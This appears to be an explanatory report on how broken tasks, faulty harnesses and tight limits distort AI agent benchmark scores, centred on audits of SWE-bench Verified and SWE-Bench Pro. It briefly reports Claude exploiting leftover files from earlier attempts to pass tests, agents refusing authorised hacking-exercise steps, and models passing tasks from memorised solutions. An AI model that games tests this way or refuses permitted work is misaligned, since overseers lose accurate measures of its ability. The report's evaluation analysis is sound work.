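# Broken tasks, faulty test software and tight limits behind low AI agent scores

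## How an agent's score is produced and how it can come out too low

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. It calls tools such as a command line or a web browser, reads the results, and decides what to do next. Developers, academic groups and government institutes measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic way of marking each attempt. The headline score is usually the percentage of tasks that the agent passes. That percentage also depends on the wording of the tasks, the software that runs them, the computers underneath and the marking rules, though people tend to read it as a fact about the agent alone. A fault in any of these can cause competent work to score zero. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that many apparent agent failures are really failures of the benchmark.

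Simpler tests of language models leave less room for this. A question-and-answer test needs a prompt, a response and a rule for marking it. An agent works in an environment where it writes programs, installs software and tries again when something breaks, so the environment becomes part of the test. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, concludes that two agents with different computing resources and time limits are not taking the same test.

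### Task, harness and scaffold

Each task in a benchmark consists of instructions, a working environment and a grader, which is the set of tests, script or judge that determines whether an attempt passes. Many tasks also include a reference solution, a known correct answer that the task's author can use to check that the grader accepts at least one correct answer. Coding benchmarks call it the gold patch, where a patch is a set of edits to existing code.

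Two layers of software surround the model during a test, and sources name them inconsistently. The harness sets up each task, runs the agent, and records and grades the outcome. The scaffold is the program around the model that gives it tools, manages its context and decides when to stop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls them the "evaluation harness" and the "agent harness (or scaffold)", so "harness" can mean either. Elsewhere, Anthropic calls the harness "the scaffold running the eval". *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "scaffold" only for the framework that manages the agent's calls, tools and context, and this report does the same.

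Whether a fault lies in the harness or the scaffold determines what a low score shows. An agent is a model plus a scaffold, so changing the scaffold produces a different agent, while changing the harness alters the test. A bug in the harness is therefore always a fault of the test. A clumsy scaffold is harder to classify because it depends on what is being measured. If the question is how good a particular product is, the scaffold is part of the product and the low score is fair. If the question is what the underlying model could do, a clumsy scaffold hides the answer much as a harness bug would.

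### One coding task from start to finish

Suppose a benchmark includes a small program that turns a file of sales records into monthly totals. The program leaves out every sale made on 29 February, and the agent's task is to fix it.

The agent starts from the instructions, which may be a user's complaint that the February totals look too low in some years. Suppose the grader also checks for a warning, in one exact wording, whenever a record has an impossible date. The complaint doesn't mention a warning, so an agent that repairs the totals but adds no warning fails. A task like this is underspecified, because its grader requires something that the instructions neither state nor let a reader infer. Anthropic gives a simpler example, in which a task asks for a script without naming a file path and the tests check for the script at one particular path. An omission does no harm if the agent can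 fill it in by looking around. Tu and colleagues' auditing procedure therefore ignores details that an agent can discover in the environment, such as file and column names, and keeps only the choices it could not discover, such as a method or threshold.

Instructions can also contradict the grader, or ask for something the supplied material makes impossible. Tu and colleagues trace many such defects to "solution fixation", in which someone writing a task has one solution in mind and its choices seem too obvious to write down. That would explain why careful people write underspecified tasks, and why rereading their own task is a poor way for them to find the gap. Anthropic suggests a better check, which is whether two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict on the same attempt.

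Before the agent's first move, the harness starts a container, an isolated computing environment with a limited share of memory and processor time. The container should hold the sales program and the software it needs, but a package may be missing or clash with another, a path in the set-up may point to a folder that does not exist, or the task may require a network connection that the container lacks. If the harness reuses a container, leftover files and memory used up by earlier attempts can spoil later ones. Anthropic points out that failures with a common cause are not independent, so ten attempts that fail because of the same memory shortage provide hardly one attempt's worth of evidence about the agent.

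The scaffold now sends the model the instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs, such as a request to run the sales program on a sample file. The scaffold runs the command in the container, adds the output to the conversation and sends the updated conversation back to the model. This cycle may repeat dozens or hundreds of times. If the model writes a tool call in a different layout from the one the scaffold requires, the command never runs, even if it was sensible. A command that waits for somebody to press a key can stall the attempt until time runs out.

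An agent can score too low because the provider is serving a degraded copy of the model. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of government AI institutes and similar bodies in nine countries and the European Union, lists possible causes. The provider may have rounded the model's internal numbers to save memory, or its software may have bugs or format the conversation wrongly. Aggregate results seldom reveal these problems, so the guide recommends first doing a small trial run and comparing its scores with those published by the developer or others. The guide formally excludes agents from its scope but notes that its practices also apply to many agent tests.

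Each attempt runs under several limits. The token budget caps how much text, counted in tokens (word fragments), the agent may read and write in one attempt. The context window limits how much text the model can take into account at one time, and when a long attempt exceeds it, the scaffold has to drop or condense the earlier part. Most harnesses also cap the number of steps or the running time, and a container that exceeds its memory limit even for a moment may shut down in the middle of a command. If a limit stops an agent halfway through repairing the leap-year bug, the agent gets a zero, just as if it had never found the bug.

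Some limits are reasonable, since someone who pays for the computing has good reason to ask what an agent can do on a fixed budget. According to Anthropic, tight limits favour agents that work efficiently and generous ones favour agents that make good use of heavy tools, and both are fair things to test. A limit becomes a fault when people read the resulting score as a measure of what the agent can do at all. Infrastructure errors are a clearer case. They end a run because the computing set-up failed, whatever the agent was doing, so the result carries little information about the agent however it is read.

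When the agent stops, the harness checks the final state, which is what the agent has left in the environment. Anthropic distinguishes this from the transcript, the full record of the attempt. An agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the booking exists in the database. In the sales example, the final state is the edited program, and a harness that collects files from the wrong folder will miss the repair.

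The grader then runs. Coding benchmarks commonly use hidden tests, some of which fail on the original program and must now pass, while others passed before and must still pass, as in the widely used benchmark SWE-bench. Tu and colleagues list five ways in which a grader can go wrong:

- it favours one implementation over others that work equally well;
- it checks something other than what the instructions requested;
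- it does not recognise every valid form of the answer;
- its numerical tolerance is too strict or too loose;
- it expects identical output from a computation that varies from run to run.

Some graders are themselves language models that compare an attempt with a written standard, and these too can cling to a single expected approach.

A reference solution protects against only some of this. If it fails its own grader, something is broken. If it passes, the author knows only that the grader accepts that one answer. The grader may well accept no other, because the same person often wrote both the solution and the tests and made the same unstated choices in both. The reference solution may also be wrong, for example because it computes the wrong quantity or reads the wrong file, and the grader then rewards agents that make the same mistake.

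Finally, the harness records the grader's verdict as a pass or fail. A fault at this step can also decide the result. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a task whose inconsistent configuration can force a score of zero whatever the agent does.

### False failures and false passes

Most of these faults cause false failures, which are attempts that the harness scores as failures even though they were correct or a fault cut them short. A false pass is an incorrect or incomplete attempt that the harness scores as a success. Some sources call these false negatives and false positives. If the hidden tests in the sales example cover only 2024, an agent that writes a special rule for 2024 and leaves every other leap year broken will pass. Leftover files can also cause false passes. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the record of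 changes that earlier attempts had left in the environment.

A loophole in a task does not by itself make a pass false. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* distinguishes between whether a shortcut exists, whether an agent used it, and whether the score then overstates the agent's ability. Likewise, an underspecified instruction does not lower an agent's score if the agent misunderstood the problem anyway.

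Some failures come from neither a lack of skill nor a malfunction in the harness. Dubois and colleagues looked into unexpectedly low scores on a set of hacking exercises and found agents that declined key steps as too dangerous. Whether to count such a refusal against the agent depends, again, on whether the tester wants to know what the agent does by default or what it can do.

### A simple model of the loss

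A rough formula shows how much these faults can take off a score:

S = p(1 − b)(1 − e)

Here S is the score that the benchmark reports and p is the true success rate, the share of tasks that the agent would pass if every task were sound and every run completed. The share of tasks that no correct answer can pass is b, and e is the share of runs lost to infrastructure errors. Take an agent that would pass 80% of sound tasks, a benchmark in which 15% of tasks are broken, and a computing set-up that loses 5% of runs. Then

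S = 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.65.

The agent loses 15 points without making any additional mistakes. On the same benchmark, a flawless agent would reach only 0.85 × 0.95, or about 81%, so if progress on a leaderboard stalls near 80%, the top agents may already be passing every task that can be passed. The faults also shrink the gaps between agents. An agent with a true rate of 70% would score about 57%, which puts it 8 points behind the better agent instead of 10, though their order stays the same.

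Solving the formula for the true rate gives the estimate p = S / ((1 − b)(1 − e)). Any error in b carries over into this estimate, and b usually comes from reviewers who disagree about what counts as broken. With a reported score of 65%, a b of 15% puts the estimate at 80%, while a b of 25% puts it at about 91%.

The formula holds only if faults are equally common in easy and hard tasks, which may not be true. Let q be the share of broken tasks that the agent would have passed if they had worked properly. The score before infrastructure errors is then p − bq, which reduces to p(1 − b) when q equals p. If the broken tasks are mostly hard, so that q is 30%, the agent loses 4.5 points instead of 12. If the agent would have passed all of them, it loses 15. The same reasoning applies to e. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Anthropic found that most runs that crashed under strict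 memory limits would have failed anyway. So the formula probably overstates the loss when faults are concentrated in hard tasks, and the number of broken tasks doesn't directly measure how many points the agent lost.

The formula also leaves out false passes, which raise the score. If a further 5% of all attempts are wrong but pass, the reported score in the example is about 70%, and the two kinds of error partly offset each other.

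### Why checking only the failures raises the score

People who suspect a benchmark usually begin with the failed attempts, which is sensible because broken tasks show up there. Anthropic remarks that when a frontier model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is most often at fault, though this rule of thumb must be less reliable on tests designed to be too hard for current models. But an audit that stops at the failures can only raise the score, because each fault found either turns a failure into a pass or removes a failure from the count.

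Suppose an agent passes 70 of 100 tasks. Reviewers read the 30 failures, judge 10 of those tasks broken and drop them, which raises the score to 70/90, or 78%. If they also read the 70 passes and find that 7 were false, those tasks stay in the count because the tasks are sound, and the score falls to 63/90, or 70%. The original score was about right because the two kinds of error cancelled out, so reviewing only the failures made it less accurate.

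Dropping the tasks also assumes that the agent would pass about 8 of the 10 if they were repaired. If the broken tasks were harder than the rest, it would pass fewer, and its score on the fully repaired benchmark would be below 78%. Where a task can be repaired, repairing it and running the agent again therefore gives better evidence than deleting it.

Dropping tasks can also bias a comparison between agents if the reviewers choose which tasks to drop by reading one agent's failures. Underspecified tasks are seldom impossible, because an agent may guess the unstated requirement or, if the benchmark draws on public code, may have seen the solution in its training data. Suppose a second agent also passed 70 tasks, including 4 of the 10 that the reviewers dropped after reading the first agent's failures. On the remaining 90 tasks it scores 66/90 against the first agent's 70/90, so it now trails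 by about 4.4 points.

Rerunning failed tasks has a similar effect. Agents vary from one attempt to the next, so an agent with a 70% chance of passing each task will pass about 70% of its failed tasks on a second try, which raises its total to about 91%. That figure measures how often at least one of two attempts succeeds, which is different from the success rate of a single attempt. A tester can fairly repeat runs that ended in infrastructure errors, but only if the rule for identifying those runs doesn't depend on whether the agent passed.

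The reviewers in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined 150 attempts from five benchmarks, all recorded as failures, and they state that this sample can estimate false failures but not false passes. Dubois and colleagues advise a broader procedure, which takes more reading. Analysts sample both passes and failures, and look in particular at runs that hit token limits or tool errors, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and agents that solve the harder tasks while failing the easier ones.

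### Why a low score matters for safety decisions

Developers use some of these scores to judge how dangerous a model could be. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes software-engineering tests as one of several measures of how far a model can act on its own under the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking severe risks. Such a policy calls for stronger precautions at higher levels of measured ability. If broken tasks hold the score down, a model may appear to be below a level it has already reached, and the developer may release it with weaker safeguards than the policy requires. NAAIMES similarly warns that testers who make too little effort to draw out a model's abilities risk seriously misjudging them.

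A score that is too high does a different kind of harm. It can trigger unnecessary precautions or persuade a customer to trust an agent with work it cannot do. Safety teams have more reason to fear a score that is too low, so it makes sense for them to search the failures first, but that is no reason to skip the passes.

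## SWE-bench and the human review that produced SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests whether a language model can repair real software, and by 2024 it was one of the most popular benchmarks for coding agents. That August, OpenAI published a review in which software developers had read most of the tasks and rejected more than two thirds of those they read. The score of OpenAI's own model, GPT-4o, doubled on 500 tasks that passed the review. The score could have risen because the review removed faulty tasks or because it removed hard ones, and telling which requires knowing where the tasks came from.

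### From bug report to task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built SWE-bench from GitHub, a website where developers share code. Users report problems with a project in short posts called issues. Developers propose fixes in pull requests, which are sets of changes that the project's maintainers discuss and may merge into the code. The team collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files.

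Each task came from one pull request. The issue text became the instructions, and a copy of the project from just before the change became the code to repair. The edits to the test files became the grader, and the remaining edits became the gold patch.

The team then ran the tests on each candidate twice, once without the gold patch and once with it. They kept a candidate only if the software installed and ran and at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. SWE-bench calls the tests that went from failing to passing FAIL_TO_PASS and those that passed both times PASS_TO_PASS.

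An agent receives the issue, averaging 195 words, and the code, averaging 438,000 lines. It never sees the tests, and its attempt passes only if every test in both groups passes.

Maintainers wrote these tests to accompany one particular fix, not to grade other people's solutions, and sometimes wrote them after a discussion in the pull request that the agent cannot read. If a test calls a function that the gold patch introduced, an agent would have to guess the function's name. Jimenez and colleagues anticipated this problem and removed every candidate task whose first test run produced Python's usual errors for a missing name. Their filter does not catch tests that require arbitrary wording or behaviour.

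### A warning that the issue never mentions

The task scikit-learn-14520 is an example of what got through. Scikit-learn is a machine learning library, and its TfidfVectorizer tool turns documents into tables of word weights. A user reading the tool's code noticed that one of its functions accepts an option called "copy" but ignores it, because the code uses a fixed value instead. The agent's only instructions are the user's issue, in which the user points to the two relevant lines and asks whether they are missing something.

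The maintainers left the option in place, still without effect, and added a warning that a later version would remove it. A competent developer could instead have made the option work, or decided that it served no purpose and deleted it. The hidden test uses the option and checks for a DeprecationWarning, Python's standard notice that a feature will be removed. The warning must state, in exact words, that the option is unused, that its deprecation began in version 0.22 and that support for it will end in 0.24. The developers settled on that wording in the pull request. An agent therefore fails if it makes the option work, or if it adds a warning with different wording. OpenAI considered the task nearly impossible to solve from the issue alone.

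The automatic checks could not catch this. The test uses only names that already existed, so the filter for missing names lets it through. It fails on the original code because no warning appears, and it passes with the gold patch, which contains the right message.

OpenAI gives a task from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, as an example of a good one. The issue is that the function kernS crashes on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The test checks that kernS returns the right result for that expression, so any correct fix will pass.

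### Replacing the computing set-up

Some tasks failed because of the machine they ran on. Jimenez and colleagues had prepared one software environment for each release of each project, using conda, a tool that installs Python and its packages. A separate environment for every task would have been safer, but they judged the manual work too great. According to SWE-bench's *Containerized Evaluation Harness* (2024), this left too much unspecified. In April 2024 the benchmark's maintainers fixed the version numbers of the packages, but results still varied with the type of computer and the user's settings, so a correct repair could pass on one machine and fail on another.

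In June 2024 the SWE-bench team released a new harness, developed with OpenAI, that runs every task in its own container. Each container starts from an image, a frozen copy of the operating system, the packages and the project's code. To save work, the harness builds the images in layers, with one base for all tasks, about 60 environments that groups of tasks share, and a final layer for each task. The gold patch now passed consistently on 2,289 of the 2,294 tasks. It also passed on all 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a subset that Jimenez and colleagues had chosen to be more self-contained.

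That result shows the environments work, at least on the machines where the maintainers tried them. It doesn't show whether the tests are fair, since scikit-learn-14520 also passes this check. Containers have not removed every difference between machines. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research organisation runs only 484 of the 500 tasks in the later, reviewed set because it has validated only those on its own infrastructure.

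### How the reviewers judged the tasks

OpenAI credits Tao Lin with first pointing out many of the faults. At about the same time, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) classified the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite by hand for their paper *Agentless*. They found that 10.0% lacked information critical to a solution, 5.0% suggested a misleading solution, and 4.3% included the exact gold patch in the issue text.

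OpenAI's review was much larger. It covered 1,699 tasks, a random sample of about three quarters of the benchmark, and employed 93 developers with Python experience. The company's engineers first carefully labelled 50 tasks and used them as an entrance test for the developers. Three developers then judged each task separately. They did not need to know the project beforehand but had time to become familiar with it.

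OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* told annotators to imagine an experienced engineer who has the code and the issue but cannot ask anyone for clarification. They were not to read the discussion beneath the issue, since an agent would not see it. They studied the gold patch and the tests only after judging the issue, looking for details, such as an error message, that the issue did not contain. They gave the issue and the tests separate severity labels, from 0 to 3, and had to justify both in writing.

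| Label | Issue text | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a solution requires | They accept every possible solution |
| 1 | There are gaps, but one sensible reading | They accept most correct solutions but may miss unusual ones |
| 2 | It is vague, and success could mean several things | They may reject perfectly reasonable solutions |
| 3 | It is almost impossible to understand without more information | They are too narrow or too broad, or look for something else |

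The instructions give scikit-learn-14520 as an example of a task that scores 2 for the issue and 3 for the tests. Developers also estimated how long each repair would take an experienced engineer, and could flag any other major reason to exclude a task.

For each question, OpenAI kept the worst of the three labels, so one developer's objection was enough to remove a task. It removed every task with a 2 or a 3 on either question or with another major flag. Using the worst label, 38.3% of tasks had an underspecified issue and 61.1% had tests that might reject a correct solution. In total, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the sample.

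The first two figures add up to 99.4%, so at least 31.1% of all tasks must have had both faults. Unfair tests were a much larger problem than the others. Removing only the tasks with unfair tests would have taken out 61.1% of the total, and the reviewers' other objections added 7.2 percentage points.

The worst-label rule inflates the 68.3%, so the figure is not an estimate of how many tasks were impossible. If all tasks were equally doubtful and the three developers judged independently, each would need to reject only about 32% of the tasks for the rule to remove 68.3%. Developers will tend to object to the same tasks, so the actual individual rate is higher than 32%, though still below 68.3%. OpenAI calls the filter probably overzealous. It preferred to lose sound tasks rather than keep faulty ones, which is reasonable for building a clean test but not for counting defects. The company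 also published all the labels, so anyone who prefers a majority vote can apply it.

### Whether the new set was merely easier

About 539 of the 1,699 tasks passed the review. OpenAI selected 500 of them and named the set SWE-bench Verified. It included as many tasks as possible that would take more than an hour and chose the rest at random.

The May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Both scores used the same scaffold, Agentless (described by Xia and colleagues), so only the tasks changed. Agentless is a borderline case of an agent scaffold, because the model does not choose its own next step. It follows a fixed sequence in which it finds the code at fault, writes several candidate repairs and selects one by running tests. The choice of scaffold considerably affects the score. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand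 and Denain, 2025) cites 23% for GPT-4o on the same 500 Verified tasks with a different scaffold, SWE-agent.

To some extent, the reviewers threw out the hard tasks. Developers estimated that 22.2% of tasks in the original benchmark would take more than an hour, which is about 377 of the 1,699. SWE-bench Verified has 45 such tasks, or 9%, even though the selection favoured them. If OpenAI kept every long task that survived the review, only about 12% of the long tasks passed, against roughly 37% of the shorter ones.

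This change in the mix is too small to explain the new score by itself. In the extreme case where GPT-4o solved no long tasks, its 16% would mean that it solved about 20.6% of the shorter ones. At that rate, it would score 18.7% on a benchmark with 9% long tasks, which accounts for less than 3 of the 17 points. A shift among the shorter tasks towards those that take a few minutes could account for more.

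OpenAI compared scores within each band of difficulty (under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and longer) to check whether the review had only changed the proportions of easy and hard tasks. If it had, scores within each band would have stayed the same. A change in proportions appears to explain the higher overall score on SWE-bench Lite, where scores within bands did not rise. On SWE-bench Verified, scores averaged over several scaffolds also rose within the bands, most clearly in the two easiest, which contain 455 of the 500 tasks.

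The instructions strengthen this check because they told developers to estimate the time for a vague issue as though somebody had clarified it. Vague and clear tasks in the same time band should therefore need about the same amount of programming, so the higher score on the clear ones suggests that vagueness and unfair tests lowered the score on the others.

The bands are crude, though. In one small trial that Brand and Denain cite, engineers took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes to fix four tasks from the band under 15 minutes. The rejected tasks could therefore still have been harder than the others in their band. Scores for tasks above an hour are also imprecise, because there are only 45 of them and one more or one fewer success changes the score by over 2 points. The check makes it unlikely that the new set is merely easier, but it doesn't show how much of the rise comes from slightly simpler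 tasks within each band.

### How many of the rejected tasks could be solved

The published scores also allow a rough estimate of how GPT-4o did on the tasks that the reviewers rejected. Let r be its success rate on them. The original 16% is an average over the 31.7% of tasks that survived and the 68.3% that did not:

16 = 0.317 × 33.2 + 0.683 × r

The surviving tasks account for about 10.5 of the 16 points, so the other 5.5 must come from the rejected tasks. That implies a success rate of about 8% on the rejected tasks, or about 93 of the 1,160 in the sample of 1,699.

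If every rejected task had been impossible, the original score would have been only 10.5%. Many were therefore possible, presumably more than the 93 that GPT-4o solved, since a single run of one model does not find every solvable task. If GPT-4o would also have solved 33.2% of the rejected tasks after repair, its actual 8% suggests that about a quarter were passable as they stood. The 33.2% is a generous assumption, because most of the long tasks are in the rejected group. If the rate were 20%, the passable share would be 40%.

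If infrastructure errors (e) are zero in the formula S = p(1 − b)(1 − e), a rise in score from 16% to 33.2% corresponds to a share of broken tasks (b) of about 52%, rather than 68.3%. The share would be lower if the rejected tasks were harder. That is still a large share of broken tasks, and it supports OpenAI's conclusion that the original benchmark understated what agents could do.

These estimates have a wide margin of error. OpenAI ran each scaffold only once, mostly with default settings. The calculation assumes that the 500 chosen tasks are representative of all 539 that survived the review, and that the sample is representative of the whole benchmark. Rounding in the 16% figure alone moves r by 0.7 points in either direction. A pass also does not show that the agent solved the problem. Some of the 8% will be sound tasks that one strict developer objected to, but the rest may include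 lucky guesses, memorized fixes and wrong fixes that passed the tests.

All of these scores are now out of date. Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks, lists Claude Opus 5 at 98% on the SWE-bench Verified tasks under 15 minutes, 97% on those up to an hour and 90% on those from one to four hours. Faults in the benchmark hid about half of GPT-4o's score in 2024, but for a model that passes nearly everything, the greater concern is passes it did not earn.

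### What the reviewers did not check

The review concentrated on false failures. OpenAI's instructions had developers judge, under the heading "False Negatives", whether all reasonable solutions would pass the tests. No question covered whether a wrong solution would also pass. Developers could report under "other issues" that tests were easy to cheat, but they were not required to check for this.

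SWE-bench can produce such false passes because its harness runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so damage elsewhere in the project can go unnoticed. Brand and Denain point out that scores on SWE-bench Verified may be too high for this reason. Writing more tests is not a simple fix, because stricter tests may accept only the gold patch, bringing back the fault the reviewers were trying to remove.

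Two years later, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared the tests with the judgement of project maintainers. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, had maintainers review patches from five models on 95 of the tasks, using their verdicts on the human gold patches as a baseline. The maintainers would not have merged many of the patches that passed the tests. Maintainers can reject a patch for its style or because it would be a burden to maintain, so a rejected patch is not always a false pass, but the result does show that passing the tests is a lower bar than satisfying a maintainer.

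The reviewers also had no reason to reject a task that gave its solution away. An issue that includes the exact repair is clear, and any fair test will accept that repair, so the task would get a 0 on both questions. Xia and colleagues removed such tasks from their version of SWE-bench Lite. Brand and Denain disagree because people who report bugs often suggest a fix, and they think a realistic benchmark should reflect this. They have a point if the goal is to measure how useful an agent would be to a maintainer, but removing the tasks is better for measuring how well a model can work out a repair by itself.

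The review did not check whether models had memorised solutions. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues had looked for signs of this by comparing models' results on tasks from pull requests made before and after the start of that year, and most models did about equally well on both. But the models solved so few tasks that the comparison could hardly have revealed much. Even when given the files that needed editing, Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones.

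OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that large models had probably seen the tasks in training. Reviewers could not confirm this by reading issues and tests, because the evidence is in what a model can reproduce from memory. OpenAI later tested models for this, and *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that all the frontier models it examined could reproduce original human fixes from the benchmark. It also reports that many of the tasks kept in 2024 still had tests that rejected correct solutions.

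## The 2026 audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the agents or from the tasks. Its own reviewers had approved all of the tasks in 2024, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes a large share of the failures to them. The company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro. In July it also audited SWE-Bench Pro, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

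### The tasks that o3 kept failing

OpenAI reviewed 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, choosing those that o3, one of its 2025 reasoning models, did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers examined each task separately, compared with three in 2024, and another team checked any fault that one of them reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

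In 49 of these tasks (35.5% of the 138), the tests require specific code details that a correct fix does not need. OpenAI called these tests narrow. In another 26 (18.8%), the tests check behaviour not described in the issue, and OpenAI called these tests wide. The remaining 7 (5.1%) have other faults.

The task pylint-4551 has narrow tests. Pylint checks Python code for mistakes, and one of its tools, pyreverse, draws diagrams of the classes in a program. A user filed an issue saying that pyreverse ignored type hints, the notes that say what kind of value a variable holds, and asked for the types to appear in its diagrams. The developers' fix added a helper function called get_annotation, a name the issue never mentions. An agent can make pyreverse read type hints without that function, but the hidden test file imports it near the top. If it is missing, Python stops with an import error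 before running any of the file's tests, and the harness records a failure without having tested the agent's fix.

The task got past two checks. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to screen out tests that fail on a missing name, and in 2024 any one of three developers could have vetoed the task.

The tests for sympy-18199 check more than the issue asks for. SymPy's function nthroot_mod looks for whole numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a given number a when divided by p. A user reported that the function misses x = 0 when p divides a. For example, if a is 289, n is 5 and p is 17, then 0 is a root because 17 divides 289, but the function does not return it. The developers fixed this in a pull request that also closed two other issues and extended the function to values of p that are not prime. The agent sees only the issue about zero, while the tests cover all three. OpenAI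 often saw models fix exactly what the issue described and then fail the tests for the other two.

### A ceiling that leaked

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that OpenAI chose because a strong model struggled with them. The 82 broken tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If no agent could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and an agent at 80.9% would be passing about 97% of the sound tasks. The slow progress of the previous six months would then be very weak evidence about the agents' abilities.

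GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. One of them, django-14725, comes from the web framework Django. Its tests require a new parameter called edit_only, which the issue does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added edit_only around version 4.1 or 4.2 and that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour. The code in the task predates that release, so a developer working only from the issue and the code could not have known about the parameter. OpenAI traces the information to Django's release notes.

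Contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in a model's training data, hides broken tasks. When a test requires a detail that the task description omits, models that remember the detail from training can pass while others fail. OpenAI found evidence that models that had seen the tasks in training were more likely to pass them because they knew these omitted details.

Thirty-one tasks are worth 6.2 points. If the passes of the agent that scored 80.9% had included 31 faulty tasks, it would have solved about 89% of the sound ones and failed roughly one in nine. The formula S = p(1 − b)(1 − e) gives 97% instead because it assumes that no agent passes a broken task. Newer results show more clearly that this assumption is false. Vals AI reports that Claude Opus 5 passed at least 97% of the tasks that should take an engineer up to an hour, which implies about 441 passes on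 those 455 tasks if the figures cover the full set. OpenAI's audit found serious faults in all but 418 of the 500 tasks, so some of those passes would be on faulty tasks.

Memory may not explain all of these passes. OpenAI acknowledges that a model might think of a function like get_annotation unprompted, and engineers who call a task nearly impossible may underestimate how often a good guess works.

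To look for memorised tasks directly, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had each task's identifier, issue text, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns to vary its questions and build on the answers. After each turn, another model rated how much new task-specific information the answers had revealed. Where it rated the evidence as strong, a further judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

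Those examples differ in strength. Gemini 3 Flash received only the identifier of a Django task, and it produced the corrected pattern for valid usernames and the exact line numbers of the change. GPT-5.2 received a fragment of an issue about missing usernames and supplied the full repair, including a check for missing passwords that the fragment did not mention. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word from the astronomy library Astropy. The repair deleted those lines, however, so a model that had read any older copy of Astropy could have recited them without knowing about the fix. OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model knew, so readers cannot work out how many points of a given score come from memory.

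### Tasks that do not run, and passes that maintainers reject

Epoch AI leaves out 16 SWE-bench Verified tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to their wording. These typically have tests that need a network connection, or project code that is incompatible with the software versions the task specifies. OpenAI and Anthropic have also left out tasks. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 before it repaired the rest for later models.

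Omitting the 16 tasks hardly changes the scores. GPT-5 Mini's 59.9% on a public leaderboard would become 59.8%. The difference would be at most 3.2 points, for a model that passed every other task and none of the 16, but at least one run on that leaderboard had already solved 11 of them. The set-up around the tasks made a much larger difference. Models' scores on the same benchmark rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026. Epoch AI had earlier put the benchmark's error rate at 5% to 10%, below the 16.4% implied by OpenAI's audit. It now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

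OpenAI chose which tasks to audit by o3's failures, so its audit could not reveal false passes among the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. A METR study that recruited maintainers gives some idea of how common poor passes may be. After adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions, METR found that roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would still not have been merged. The agents, which date from mid-2024 to late 2025, had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor would, so METR does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what they can do.

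### The replacement

SWE-Bench Pro comes from Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluation services to AI developers. Its public part has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, and a private part uses code not on the open web. Professional engineers built a container for each project for Scale AI, which then searched the project's history for pairs of consecutive commits (saved sets of changes). It kept a pair if the second commit fixed a bug or added a feature and came with both kinds of test that SWE-bench uses, FAIL_TO_PASS and PASS_TO_PASS. To reduce guessing, the instructions also list requirements drawn from the reference solution.

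The graders therefore have the same origin as those of the older benchmark. The *SWE-Bench Pro* paper nonetheless presents the benchmark as resistant to contamination and reports a top score of only 23.3%, by GPT-5. In February, OpenAI's probes had found some memorised material in SWE-Bench Pro too, but the cases were rarer and milder than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete gold patch. The Center for AI Safety also replaced SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Bench Pro on its public dashboard to get a clearer signal of advanced coding ability, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

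Scale AI had already repaired some faults by then. According to the notes to its *SWE-Bench Pro* code, it removed outdated tests in February, including some that required the year to be 2025. No solution could have passed those after 2025.

### OpenAI's second audit

The July audit began with an automated filter that read the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks. The filter flagged 286 tasks, which two groups then reviewed in parallel, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

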